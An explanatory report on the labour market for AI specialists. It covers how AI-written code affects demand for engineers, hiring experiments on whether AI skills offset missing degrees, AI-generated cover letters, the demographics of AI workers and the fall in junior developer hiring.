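In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, cited by Stanford HAI, about a third of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, while 43% expected little or no change. The share expecting cuts was 35% at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion and 30% at smaller ones. Software engineering, service operations and supply chains were among the functions where respondents expected the most reductions.

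These expectations may be exaggerated. In nearly every function, more respondents expected cuts in the coming year than had seen any in the past year. Stanford HAI also cites a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which points to a fall in employment of only 0.7% over three years. The two surveys need not conflict. If all firms were of similar size, and a third of them cut 2% of their staff while the rest made no change, total employment would fall by about 0.7%. In Britain, ManpowerGroup found that only 10% of employers were using AI and automation to replace staff.

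Software engineering also includes many people who are not AI specialists. Executives at a bank that dismissed ten web developers and hired two machine-learning engineers would report a cut. PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) shows that British job advertisements asking for AI skills rose by 61% in 2025 while overall vacancies fell by 6.6%, though jobs using AI drove the recovery.

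### AI-written code and the number of engineers

AI companies were the first to let AI write most of their code, and they have kept hiring. Anthropic said in its securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. The filing also shows that the company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI plans to more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, including in research and engineering, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). Both companies' staff figures include people who aren't engineers, such as salespeople and lawyers.

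Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so AI can write 90% of the code without replacing 90% of the engineers. Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours on a project, 40 of them writing code and the rest deciding what to build, preparing data, testing and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 90% of the code, it saves 36 hours, but the engineer spends 12 more hours checking that code, so the project takes 76 hours.

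An employer with a fixed number of projects needs 24% fewer engineers. But projects are now cheaper, so the employer may want more of them, and about 32% more would keep every engineer busy. If engineers' time is the only cost and their pay stays the same, then:

engineers needed, relative to before = 0.76^(1 − r)

where r measures how strongly the number of projects responds to cost. When r is 2, for example, a 1% fall in cost leads to about 2% more projects.

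| Response to lower cost (r) | Change in number of projects | Change in number of engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −24% |
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +32% | none |
| 2 | +73% | +32% |

AI reduces demand for specialists if r is below 1. A value below 1 seems plausible for the bank's fraud team, because a bank with one good fraud model has little use for a second, however cheap it is. But AI could raise demand by lowering the cost of projects that were previously too expensive. The bank may have wanted models for loan applications and customer complaints for years, and a small insurer that could never afford an AI team may now hire its first engineer.

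Engineers' time is only part of a project's cost, which makes it harder for cheaper engineering to create enough new work to make up for the time saved. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on staff. If engineers account for a quarter of a project's cost, saving 24% of their time lowers the total by only 6%. Employers would then have to take on 32% more projects to need as much engineering time as before.

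Anthropic's growth is weak evidence of how cheaper code affects employment elsewhere, because a company whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier would hire in any case. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. At the old ratio, the same revenue would have required almost five times as many people. The rise shows that demand can grow much faster than employment, though better models and higher sales per customer may explain much of it.

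Demand for specialists could fall further if AI takes over more than writing code. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI do the work of improving AI. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the example, AI that also chose what to build and checked the results would save most of the remaining 76 hours. Companies might still start more projects as they become cheaper, but these would create little work for engineers if AI could do nearly all of it.

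Until then, AI may change which engineers employers want more than it changes how many they want. Checking AI-written code takes experience, while beginners have often learned by writing simple code that AI can now produce. A firm could therefore hire fewer beginners, as falling employment among young software developers suggests, and still report that senior jobs are hard to fill. If many firms hire fewer beginners for several years, fewer people will gain the experience that senior jobs require.

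Slower growth in demand would also shrink a shortage before ending it. In the city used earlier to illustrate Arrow's model, employers wanted 75 more AI specialists each year and the shortage settled at 300. If AI tools reduced that growth to 40 a year, the shortage would settle at 160, and many employers would presumably still tell surveys that they could not find people.

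## Hiring experiments: whether AI skills can make up for a missing degree

Surveys record why employers say they reject applicants, but not how they would treat a capable applicant without the usual degree. Researchers can test this by changing one part of an application, such as an AI skill or a degree, and keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three recent experiments varied AI skills, and one also varied education. In that experiment, recruiters chose less-educated software engineers with AI skills almost as often as better-educated engineers without them. But the recruiters were answering a survey, and every candidate met the minimum education in the advertisement.

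### 1,185 applications to British employers

In a correspondence study, researchers send made-up applications to real vacancies and count the replies. For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to British employers and randomly chose which applications listed AI qualifications. Between March and November 2021, they applied for one entry-level job per company in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering or logistics. An earlier draft, *Do AI skills improve employment chances?* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2024), describes the method.

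The made-up applicant had a relevant master's degree and a year's experience. The AI version of the CV added skills such as machine learning or IBM Watson (a family of AI products) to the personal statement, skills list, education and job history. It also listed an online AI course.

Employers invited 52 of the 594 applicants with AI skills to an interview (8.75%) and 43 of the 591 without (7.28%). The difference is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.6, which gives a 95% range from about −1.6 to +4.6. So AI skills may have made no difference, or may have raised an applicant's chances of an interview by more than half. The experiment could reliably detect only an effect of 4.2 points or more. Detecting a true effect of 1.5 points would have taken roughly 11,000 applications.

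The results varied by field. The table shows interview invitations and, separately, positive replies of any kind, such as a request to call back.

| Field | Interviews, with AI skills | Interviews, without | Positive replies, with AI skills | Positive replies, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Engineering | 10% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Human resources | 9% | 6% | 12% | 15% |
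| Logistics | 9% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| IT | 5% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Finance | 3% | 3% | 6% | 6% |

Only the differences in positive replies for marketing and engineering were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An economics blog post, *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), warns against reading much into them, because when researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. If AI skills had no effect anywhere, six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result 26% of the time and two or more about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore a less plausible explanation for both results together than for one alone. But the researchers also compared interview invitations, and these extra comparisons made chance results more likely.

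In IT, the field closest to AI development, applicants with AI skills did worse than those without. They received five invitations and the other group received ten, from about 100 applications each. These numbers are too small to show that AI skills did any harm.

The researchers avoided jobs that involve developing AI. Employers hiring for those jobs usually want to see published research or code shared on GitHub, and a researcher cannot easily or ethically fake either. Anyone who tried this method on machine-learning engineers would face the same obstacle. Because every applicant had a master's degree, the experiment cannot show whether AI skills can make up for not having one.

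### Two pairs of economics students

Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, found a much larger effect using real people. Four economics students at an English university, two men and two women, let a research team apply for jobs on their behalf. One man and one woman had taken a module on AI in business, with 12 lectures and eight computer seminars. The other two had taken a business module that taught conventional data analysis. From August to December 2022, the team sent both men's applications to 680 firms and both women's to another 658.

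In Anglia Ruskin University's *AI knowledge gets your foot in the door*, 54% of the firms invited the man with AI training and 28% invited the man without it. For the women, the figures were 50% and 32%. Of the 680 firms that received the men's applications, 181 invited both men, 188 invited only the one with AI training, and eight invited only the one without it.

A split of 188 to eight is too uneven to be chance, but something other than AI could have caused part of it. The same two students always had the AI training, so anything else that employers preferred in their applications would look like an effect of AI. Drydakis matched the students on age, grades, schooling and hobbies. In a pilot, 85 managers rated the two kinds of application almost equally for business skills, analytical skills and overall quality. That makes a large difference in quality unlikely, though it is odd that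 employers then invited one kind nearly twice as often. The cover letters may help explain this. One described applying machine learning to business cases, while the other described learning how businesses operate, which is less distinctive.

The students with AI training also received invitations for jobs with 12% to 13% higher advertised pay. This doesn't mean an employer would have paid them more than their classmates for the same job. All four students had degrees, so this experiment can't show what AI training does for someone without one.

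### Choosing between two CVs

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone varied both AI skills and education in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up candidates whose features vary at random. In August and September 2025 they recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in Britain or the United States. Each saw 10 to 15 pairs of CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and chose which candidate in each pair to invite, for a total of 22,195 choices.

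One candidate in each pair had no AI skills. The other either had none, claimed some without proof, or held a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a university or a technology company. The skills fitted the job. Office assistants used AI for scheduling and reports. Software engineers used it to find bugs, and could also connect language models to applications or work with PyTorch. These engineering skills overlapped with AI development, although the job was not an AI specialist role.

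AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 8 to 15 percentage points, from the 50% expected between two candidates of the same age and education. The more important comparison is between a candidate who has AI skills and a disadvantage and one who has neither. The percentages below are calculated from the study's regression coefficients for six-month contracts and combine all four kinds of AI skill.

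| Job | Same age and education | Less education than the rival | About 60, rival about 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 65% | 46% | 48% |
| Office assistant | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| Graphic designer | 56% | 37% | 38% |

AI skills made up for less education among office assistants and nearly did so among software engineers, but graphic designers with AI skills and less education still lost to better-educated rivals nearly two times in three. These figures may understate the effect of AI skills, because in about half of the unequal pairs the better-educated or younger rival had a relevant non-AI certificate, which for software engineers was in Amazon's cloud services.

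The researchers also estimated how much each kind of AI skill helped the less-educated candidates. They used a logistic regression, which converts a total score x into a probability:

probability of an invitation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

For less-educated software engineers, self-reported AI skills raise the score by 0.86, from −1.26 to −0.40, which raises the corresponding probability from 22% to 40%.

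These percentages describe the model's reference case, and the average candidate did better. For older software engineers without AI skills, for example, the reference case also comes to 22%, but the researchers put the engineers' predicted chance at 38%. The starting point has little effect on the gain. A candidate who began at 38% would rise to 59% with the same 0.86, a gain of 21 points instead of 18.

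### How much education was missing

The educational gap in this experiment was small. The less-educated candidates typically had a two-year associate's degree instead of a bachelor's. Those considered for office assistant jobs had a high school diploma with a vocational certificate.

The software engineer advertisement asked for an associate's degree or at least three years' experience, and listed a bachelor's degree as a preference. The office job required only a high school diploma. All the less-educated candidates were therefore eligible, so the experiment measured how far AI skills offset a preference for graduates. An employer that requires a bachelor's degree may reject such candidates before anyone reads about their AI skills, as the bank with 500 applicants did.

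Someone with no college education who taught themselves to build neural networks differs even more from the people in this experiment, as does an applicant for a research post or for a senior machine-learning job where employers expect years of work on similar systems. None of the three experiments tested jobs like these.

### Whether certificates help

Stephany and colleagues conclude that a university certificate is especially valuable to office assistants without a bachelor's degree. They also conclude that it clearly outweighs a self-reported skill, but their estimates don't support this. The table gives the increase in less-educated candidates' scores compared with having no AI skills. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.14 or 0.15.

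| AI skill on the CV | Software engineer | Graphic designer | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| LinkedIn certificate | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Company certificate | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| University certificate | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.02 |

For office assistants, the estimated effect is 1.02 for the university certificate and 0.93 for the self-reported skill. The 0.09 gap is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so the data do not clearly show a difference between the two. In the reference case, the certificate would raise the chance of an invitation from 70% to 72%.

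For software engineers, all three certificates scored lower than a claim of AI skills with no proof. For all three jobs, the LinkedIn certificate scored lower than such a claim, and also in the separate tests with older candidates. If the two were equally valuable, the certificate would score lower in all six tests less than 2% of the time.

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, the candidates who reported their own skills also mentioned AI in their job histories. Recruiters may have read that as experience, which could explain why they seemed to trust a bare claim more than evidence. When asked directly, 86% of recruiters rated years of relevant work experience as very or extremely valuable, compared with 63% for formal education, 51% for relevant AI skills, 40% for short university-branded courses and 34% for short courses from general online platforms.

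Certificates might still help in real hiring, where employers have reason to suspect that applicants exaggerate. Recruiters choosing between fictional candidates in an experiment face no consequences if they believe exaggerated claims.

### Older candidates and recruiters who use AI

Older candidates without AI skills had a predicted chance of about 30% as graphic designers, 35% as office assistants and 38% as software engineers. Engineers with a university or company certificate reached 50–55%, according to Stephany and colleagues. Combining all kinds of AI skill gives slightly lower figures, 48% for six-month jobs and 44% for permanent ones, possibly because recruiters expect a 60-year-old to leave a permanent job sooner.

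Each CV showed the candidate's age at the top, so the age difference was hard to miss. Real recruiters often have to guess age from dates, and some older applicants leave out early jobs for this reason. The penalty could therefore be smaller in practice.

Recruiters who used AI in their own work valued AI skills more in candidates. Among recruiters who used it daily or weekly, software engineers with AI skills were chosen over otherwise similar candidates almost 75% of the time. Among those who used it monthly or less, AI skills made little difference, and most candidates with them were chosen close to 50–55% of the time. The researchers did not assign recruiters to use AI, so the difference could reflect the recruiters' industry or general enthusiasm for technology. Either way, the value of an AI skill to an applicant depends partly on who reads the CV.

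Attitudes to AI also varied by job. Among recruiters whose written comments mentioned AI, 44% of those choosing graphic designers were negative about it, compared with 22% of those choosing software engineers. Some wanted a designer who could do the job without AI.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three results are closer than they look, because a gain of 15 percentage points is proportionally smaller when applicants start at 50% than when they start at 7%. They are easier to compare as odds, which are the chance of getting an invitation divided by the chance of not getting one.

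In the conjoint experiment, AI skills multiplied the odds by about 1.4 to 1.9 for candidates who were otherwise equal. In the 2021 applications they multiplied the odds by about 1.2, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 1.9. That range includes the whole conjoint result, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. If British employers in 2021 had favoured AI skills as strongly as the recruiters did in 2025, they would have invited roughly 10% to 13% of the applicants with AI skills instead of 8.75%. Drydakis's figures imply larger multiples, about 3 for the men and 2 for the women.

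People are also poor judges of how hiring works in practice. As a check on their experiment, Danilov and colleagues showed their CVs to 771 people with hiring experience and asked how many of 50 companies had invited each applicant. The average guess was 31 for the CV with AI skills and 29 for the one without. The true figure was about four in both cases. (The guesses about the effect of AI skills were not so bad in proportion, since they implied about 10% more invitations and the observed difference was 20%.)

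The check rules out one explanation for the weak result in 2021, that employers overlooked the AI skills. About 95% of the respondents remembered which CV had mentioned AI, and 57% agreed that the skills would make the applicant significantly better at the job. They rated the applicant with AI skills higher for digital and cognitive skills but slightly lower for social skills. They also considered both versions of the applicant somewhat overqualified, as one might expect when someone with a master's degree applies for an assistant's job, and an extra qualification may add little to such an application.

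AI skills probably have a larger effect when recruiters can compare two applicants. In the 2021 study, each company received one application from the researchers, among many from other people. Drydakis sent applications from two similar students to the same firm, and the conjoint experiment showed two CVs side by side. When candidates differ in little else, a recruiter may choose one because of the AI skill.

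The dates of the experiments also matter, because ChatGPT appeared after the first one and near the end of Drydakis's. Few marketing managers in 2021 would have known what to do with an assistant who understood IBM Watson, while an office manager in 2025 could easily imagine an assistant who used AI to write reports. But the date cannot explain why Drydakis found the largest effect in 2022.

A bigger experiment on real vacancies would help, and one is planned. *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability* (Cao et al., 2026) describes a registered plan to send 50,000 made-up applications between February and August 2026. If half of them mentioned AI and employers invited about 8% of applicants, this experiment could detect a difference in invitation rates of about 0.7 percentage points.

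### When AI writes the application

In all three experiments, applicants with AI skills competed against similar applicants without them. Their advantage disappears if everyone claims the same skills, and AI may make such claims so easy that they no longer work as signals in Spence's sense.

On Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, each bid includes a cover letter explaining why the worker is suitable. On April 19, 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that writes the letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months and measured how closely each letter matched the wording of the job description.

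The tool made letters much more tailored, and workers whose earlier letters were less tailored gained most. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters were written with it. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so some of the drop may be due to AI writing in general.

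Employers turned to evidence that is harder to fake. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which depends on past reviews, rose by 22%. That favours established workers over newcomers. A self-taught coder with no degree or previous clients could once show care and understanding in a good letter, but employers now have less reason to trust such letters.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tried to estimate how much this harms capable workers, using coding jobs on the same site. Before AI writing tools became common, a noticeably better-tailored letter (one standard deviation above another) improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Workers who put more effort into their letters were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After the tools spread, letters no longer predicted success.

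They then built a model of the market as it was before the tools and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers in the model could not tell good workers from bad by their records, because reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to charge more, so they were hired less often when employers chose mainly on price.

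This is probably an upper estimate, since employers in the model cannot introduce a new test or ask for a work sample. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the tool's launch, although their data covered only the first five months. Both studies concern short freelance jobs. Employers filling permanent posts normally interview applicants, so they rely less on what applicants write.

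However, interviews take time, and people send more applications when writing them is easier. Cui and colleagues cite a report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year. The same rise at the bank described earlier would turn 500 applications into 725, while its engineers could still interview only 20 people. Even a capable graduate's chance of an interview would fall from 10% to 7%.

A skills test could lose its value in the same way as a cover letter. In the earlier example, about 65% of those who passed the bank's programming exercise could do the job. Suppose applicants now take the exercise at home with an AI assistant, and 90% of the capable ones and 70% of the rest pass. Only 38% of those who pass can do the job, compared with 50% of applicants with a relevant degree, so the degree is now the more accurate filter. The bank could restore the exercise's value by supervising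 it, but that would take up some of the staff time it had hoped to save.

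## Who holds AI specialist jobs and who is missing

In rich countries, most AI specialists are men and most are graduates. Estimates of how many are women or immigrants differ widely because official surveys do not identify AI specialists. The make-up of the workforce depends on who studied computing, who applied and who stayed, as well as on how recruiters judge applications, which is the factor that hiring experiments isolate.

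### Estimating who AI specialists are

In *The Supply, Demand, and Characteristics of the AI Workforce across OECD Countries*, Green and Lamby (2023) combined job advertisements with labour-force surveys, which are large official surveys that record people's occupation, education, sex, age and birthplace. They used much the same method as CSET, multiplying the number of people in each occupation by the share of American advertisements for it that listed at least one AI skill. For software developers, that share was about 5%. They estimated that the AI workforce made up 0.34% of employment in the average country in 2019, up from 0.07% in 2011. To estimate how many of these workers were women, they split each occupation by sex and applied the same share to both groups. They did the same for education, age and birthplace.

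An invented country with two occupations shows how this works.

| Occupation | People | Women | Advertisements asking for AI skills | Estimated AI workers | Estimated women among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 100,000 | 20% | 5% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Marketing managers | 100,000 | 55% | 2% | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The estimate is 2,100 women among 7,000 AI workers, or 30%. But the method assumes that female and male software developers are equally likely to work on AI. If women held only 500 of the AI jobs in software and 600 of those in marketing, their share would be 16%, but the surveys and advertisements would be the same.

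Green and Lamby also applied the American shares to every country, so the differences they report between countries reflect only each country's mix of occupations. Livestock farming ranked among the ten occupations with the highest demand for AI skills, probably because employers advertise few farm jobs online and those few tend to be technical.

### Degrees, age and pay

By this method, two-thirds of AI workers had a tertiary degree, compared with 38% of all workers. The share among AI workers ranged from just over 50% in Italy to more than 75% in Lithuania and Belgium.

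The estimate that a third of AI specialists have no degree may be too high. The method assumes that if 40% of a country's software developers lack a degree, 40% of its AI developers do too. But British advertisements for AI jobs state an education requirement nearly three times as often as other job advertisements. In the ten occupations with the highest demand for AI skills, more than 75% of workers had degrees, which is probably closer to the true share among people who build AI.

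Among AI workers, 44% were under 40, compared with 45% of other graduates. These figures come mostly from 2018 and 2019, so they predate generative AI.

Green and Lamby also looked for signs of a shortage. Between 2017 and 2019 the AI workforce grew by 63%, but its average hourly pay rose by only 7%, compared with 9% for all workers. They suggest that the supply of AI workers may have kept up with demand. This is weak evidence, because the pay figure is an average over everyone in occupations such as software development. If the 5% of developers with AI skills had got a 30% rise and the rest 7%, average pay for developers would have risen by only about 8%.

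### The share of women

Green and Lamby estimate that women make up 35% of the AI workforce, compared with 53% of employed graduates. Their figures for the United States are similar to an earlier estimate of 36%, but they note that LinkedIn, which can examine individual profiles, found a share below 20% in 2019. Stanford HAI now uses LinkedIn data to put women at 34.3% of American AI talent. It also says the balance between the sexes has been mostly flat since 2016, so the higher figure probably reflects a wider LinkedIn definition of AI talent.

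The definition makes a large difference in Europe too. For *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), the European think tank Interface identified 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide from public career profiles. It used a language model to sort them by how closely they worked with AI, and estimated each person's sex from their first name.

| Who counts | Source | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People who know about AI but mostly do other work, EU | Interface | 36.7% |
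| People estimated to have AI skills, OECD countries | Green and Lamby | 35% |
| AI talent on LinkedIn, United States | Stanford HAI | 34.3% |
| Software and data professionals, EU | Interface | 24.9% |
| AI researchers and engineers, EU | Interface | 20.9% |

The more closely a definition fits people who build AI, the fewer women it includes. The true difference between Interface's groups may be even larger, because its language model classified only 80 of 100 test profiles correctly, and misclassification tends to make groups look more alike.

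Accounts of the trend also seem to conflict. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) reports, also from LinkedIn data, that the gap between men and women narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. But a gap can narrow almost everywhere by too little to notice on a chart. The International Labour Organization estimates, according to eTrade for all, that women made up about 30% of the world's AI workforce in 2022, four percentage points more than in 2016. At that pace they would reach half in about 2052. Women's share is falling in some countries, including Germany, where it dropped from 21.4% of AI researchers and engineers in April 2024 to 19.3% in September 2025, even as the country's AI industry grew.

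### Immigrants, ethnicity and place

Estimates of how many AI workers are immigrants differ even more. Green and Lamby found that about 8% of AI workers in the average country were foreign-born, much the same as among all employed graduates. Switzerland had the highest share, at 30%. In the United States, the share was 10%, compared with 7% among all employed graduates.

Interface used the country of people's first degree as a guide to where they came from. In September 2025, 19.0% of AI professionals in the United States had taken that degree in India and 7.7% in China. Together, these two groups make up more than a quarter of the workforce, so Green and Lamby's estimate of 10% is probably much too low for AI specialists today. The later date and different definition explain part of the difference, but Green and Lamby's method would also miss immigrants if they were more likely than American-born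 developers to work on AI.

Data from online career profiles can also be misleading. In Finland, the share of AI professionals who had trained in the country rose from 50.2% to 59.1% in 17 months. If nobody left, the workforce would have had to grow by at least 22%, even if every newcomer had trained in Finland. That is possible in a fast-growing field, but changes in who keeps an online profile may explain some of the rise.

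Neither Green and Lamby nor Interface reports ethnicity. Birthplace is not a substitute for it, since a Black engineer from Chicago and a white one from Boston are both American-born. Researchers could apply Green and Lamby's method to surveys that record ethnicity, but only by assuming that Black and white developers are equally likely to work on AI, which is what they would be trying to find out.

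AI specialists are also concentrated in a few places. San Francisco has about 24 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, according to Interface, while Singapore, the country with the highest concentration, has about seven. Bengaluru has more than 207,000 AI professionals, over twice as many as any American city. Interface reports median software salaries of $12,000 in the surrounding state of Karnataka and $131,450 in the United States. A company that cannot fill a job in San Francisco may find plenty of candidates in Bengaluru if it is willing to employ them there.

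### Where women drop out

A low share of women among AI specialists could arise before anyone applies, during hiring, or afterwards. The table follows 1,000 computing graduates in each of four invented countries. Each cell gives the number of women, then the number of men.

| Country | Graduates | Hired as AI specialists | Still AI specialists ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 / 800 | 100 / 400 | 80 / 320 |
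| B | 500 / 500 | 100 / 400 | 80 / 320 |
| C | 500 / 500 | 400 / 400 | 80 / 320 |
| D | 360 / 640 | 180 / 480 | 90 / 360 |

Women end up as 20% of specialists in all four countries, so a count of current specialists cannot show how the countries differ. In country A, few women study computing, but employers treat them the same as men. In B, women are a quarter as likely as men to be hired, either because employers reject them or because they do not apply. In C, 80% of the women leave, compared with 20% of the men. Country D has a smaller problem at every stage, and the effects multiply. Encouraging girls to study computing would help in A, but in C most of the extra graduates would eventually leave.

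In real countries, many women seem to be missing from the field before anyone applies for a job. Interface reports that women receive nearly 60% of all degrees in OECD countries but only 22% of bachelor's degrees and 29% of master's degrees in information and communication technologies. As in country A, these figures are close to women's share of the workforce, which is 20.9% of AI researchers and engineers in the EU. The match is rough, because many specialists graduated years ago or studied mathematics or physics. The OECD's *Algorithm and Eve* suggests that stereotypes discourage schoolgirls from scientific careers despite their showing similar aptitude to boys, and that a lack of role models affects their choice of subjects.

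People who do not study computing at university may have few later chances to learn it. Green and Lamby found that 16% of AI workers had taken training in the previous four weeks, compared with 18% of all employed graduates, and only a fifth of AI workers' training was in computing. They take this as a sign that adult learning is not a major source of AI skills, though people also learn from colleagues in ways that surveys do not record as training.

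If employers drop degree requirements and recruit more people from vocational courses, the AI workforce could become more male. In the EU, women make up 15.4% of vocational students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, a smaller share than among computing graduates.

There is less evidence about hiring. The OECD lists discrimination by recruiters as one cause of the gap in technology jobs but gives no figures for AI specialists. Interface reports that European employers disproportionately hire men for entry-level AI and data jobs, though this could simply reflect who applies. In the experiment with two pairs of economics students, firms invited the AI-trained man only slightly more often than the AI-trained woman, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

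Women may also be less likely to apply. *Algorithm and Eve* cites a Danish study in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points among people with similar tasks in the same workplace, and the best explanation was that women more often said they needed training first. The study did not examine job applications, but if women are similarly cautious about applying, an advertisement listing 15 skills will deter more women than men.

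Interface's *AI's Missing Link* (2024) found that women made up 22% of AI professionals worldwide but less than 14% of senior executives in the field. Employers may promote women less often, or women may leave at higher rates. The gap would also exist without either if women had made up 14% of the people who entered the field 20 years ago.

In the Netherlands, women's share of software and data professionals in AI fell from 28.0% to 24.6% between April 2024 and September 2025. Interface describes the country as losing women from these jobs. The share would have fallen this much if one woman in six had left and nobody else had left or joined, or if no women had left and the workforce had grown by 14% with only men joining. Only records that follow the same people over time could show what happened.

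### Fewer young developers

Employers who say they cannot find AI specialists may still have little interest in hiring beginners. In American payroll records, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its 2022 peak and September 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Employment of older developers continued to grow. (Interface mistakenly dates the fall among young developers from 2024.)

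Most software developers do not build AI, and the same pattern appears in other occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones:

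0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young people arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more left.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It is smaller after adjusting for the education an occupation requires, and smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT was released. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computing occupations.

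### Junior hiring at firms that adopt generative AI

A more direct test is whether junior employment falls at firms that adopt AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, revised May 2026), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared about 281,000 American firms using the online résumés of 65 million workers.

The researchers classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to identify the actual integrator jobs among the 603,000 matches. The model identified about 132,000, from 10,433 firms. These were 3.7% of all firms but accounted for 16% of employment.

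Hosseini and Lichtinger mainly compare how employment changed over time at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. For example, if junior employment stayed at 100 at adopters but rose from 100 to 110 elsewhere, it would be 9% lower at adopters than if it had kept pace. They found a gap of about this size within six quarters of the start of 2023, after similar trends in both groups from 2015 to 2022. Senior employment showed no such break.

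A general slowdown at adopters could produce the same gap, but it would probably reduce both junior and senior employment, so the researchers also compared the two within each firm. The gap was again about 9%. Fewer juniors left adopters than before, so junior employment fell because these firms hired less. The fall was largest among graduates of middle-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

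Junior employment at adopters began to fall behind early in 2023, but most of these firms first advertised for an integrator later that year or in 2024, which raises doubt about the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut back on hiring for work they expected AI to take over, though they cannot test this with their data. They also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower eight quarters after it, with no significant difference beforehand, which makes coincidence less likely.

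Adopters also differ from other firms in ways that might explain the result. They have about 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and more than half are in information or professional services. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger addressed this by comparing firms in the same industry, and found no sign that junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to interest rates. But firms in the same industry may still have expanded by very different amounts in 2021.

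The study also cannot measure the effect on the whole economy. If an adopter turns away a graduate and another firm then hires them, the gap between the two firms widens but total employment stays the same.

Other evidence makes it less certain that AI caused the fall in young people's employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found from public American data that young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to other industries and older workers. The same calculation gives a fall of 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed. In those recessions, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too, but this time their employment does not seem to have fallen. Meng and Chen also cite a Danish study that found no extra decline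 in early-career employment at workplaces that had adopted AI, and another study in which firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

### Whether the shortage includes beginners

Beginners who can build AI may be doing better than other young developers. Interface reports that AI, data and analytics jobs are the only European technology jobs with growing entry-level demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply.

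Unemployment among recent graduates could show whether employers are leaving qualified beginners without work. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that it has risen in the United States while overall unemployment has remained largely stable, but the figure covers graduates in every subject, so it is weak evidence about computing in particular. Stanford HAI reports that between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed, so the general rise in unemployment does not suggest that AI is the cause.

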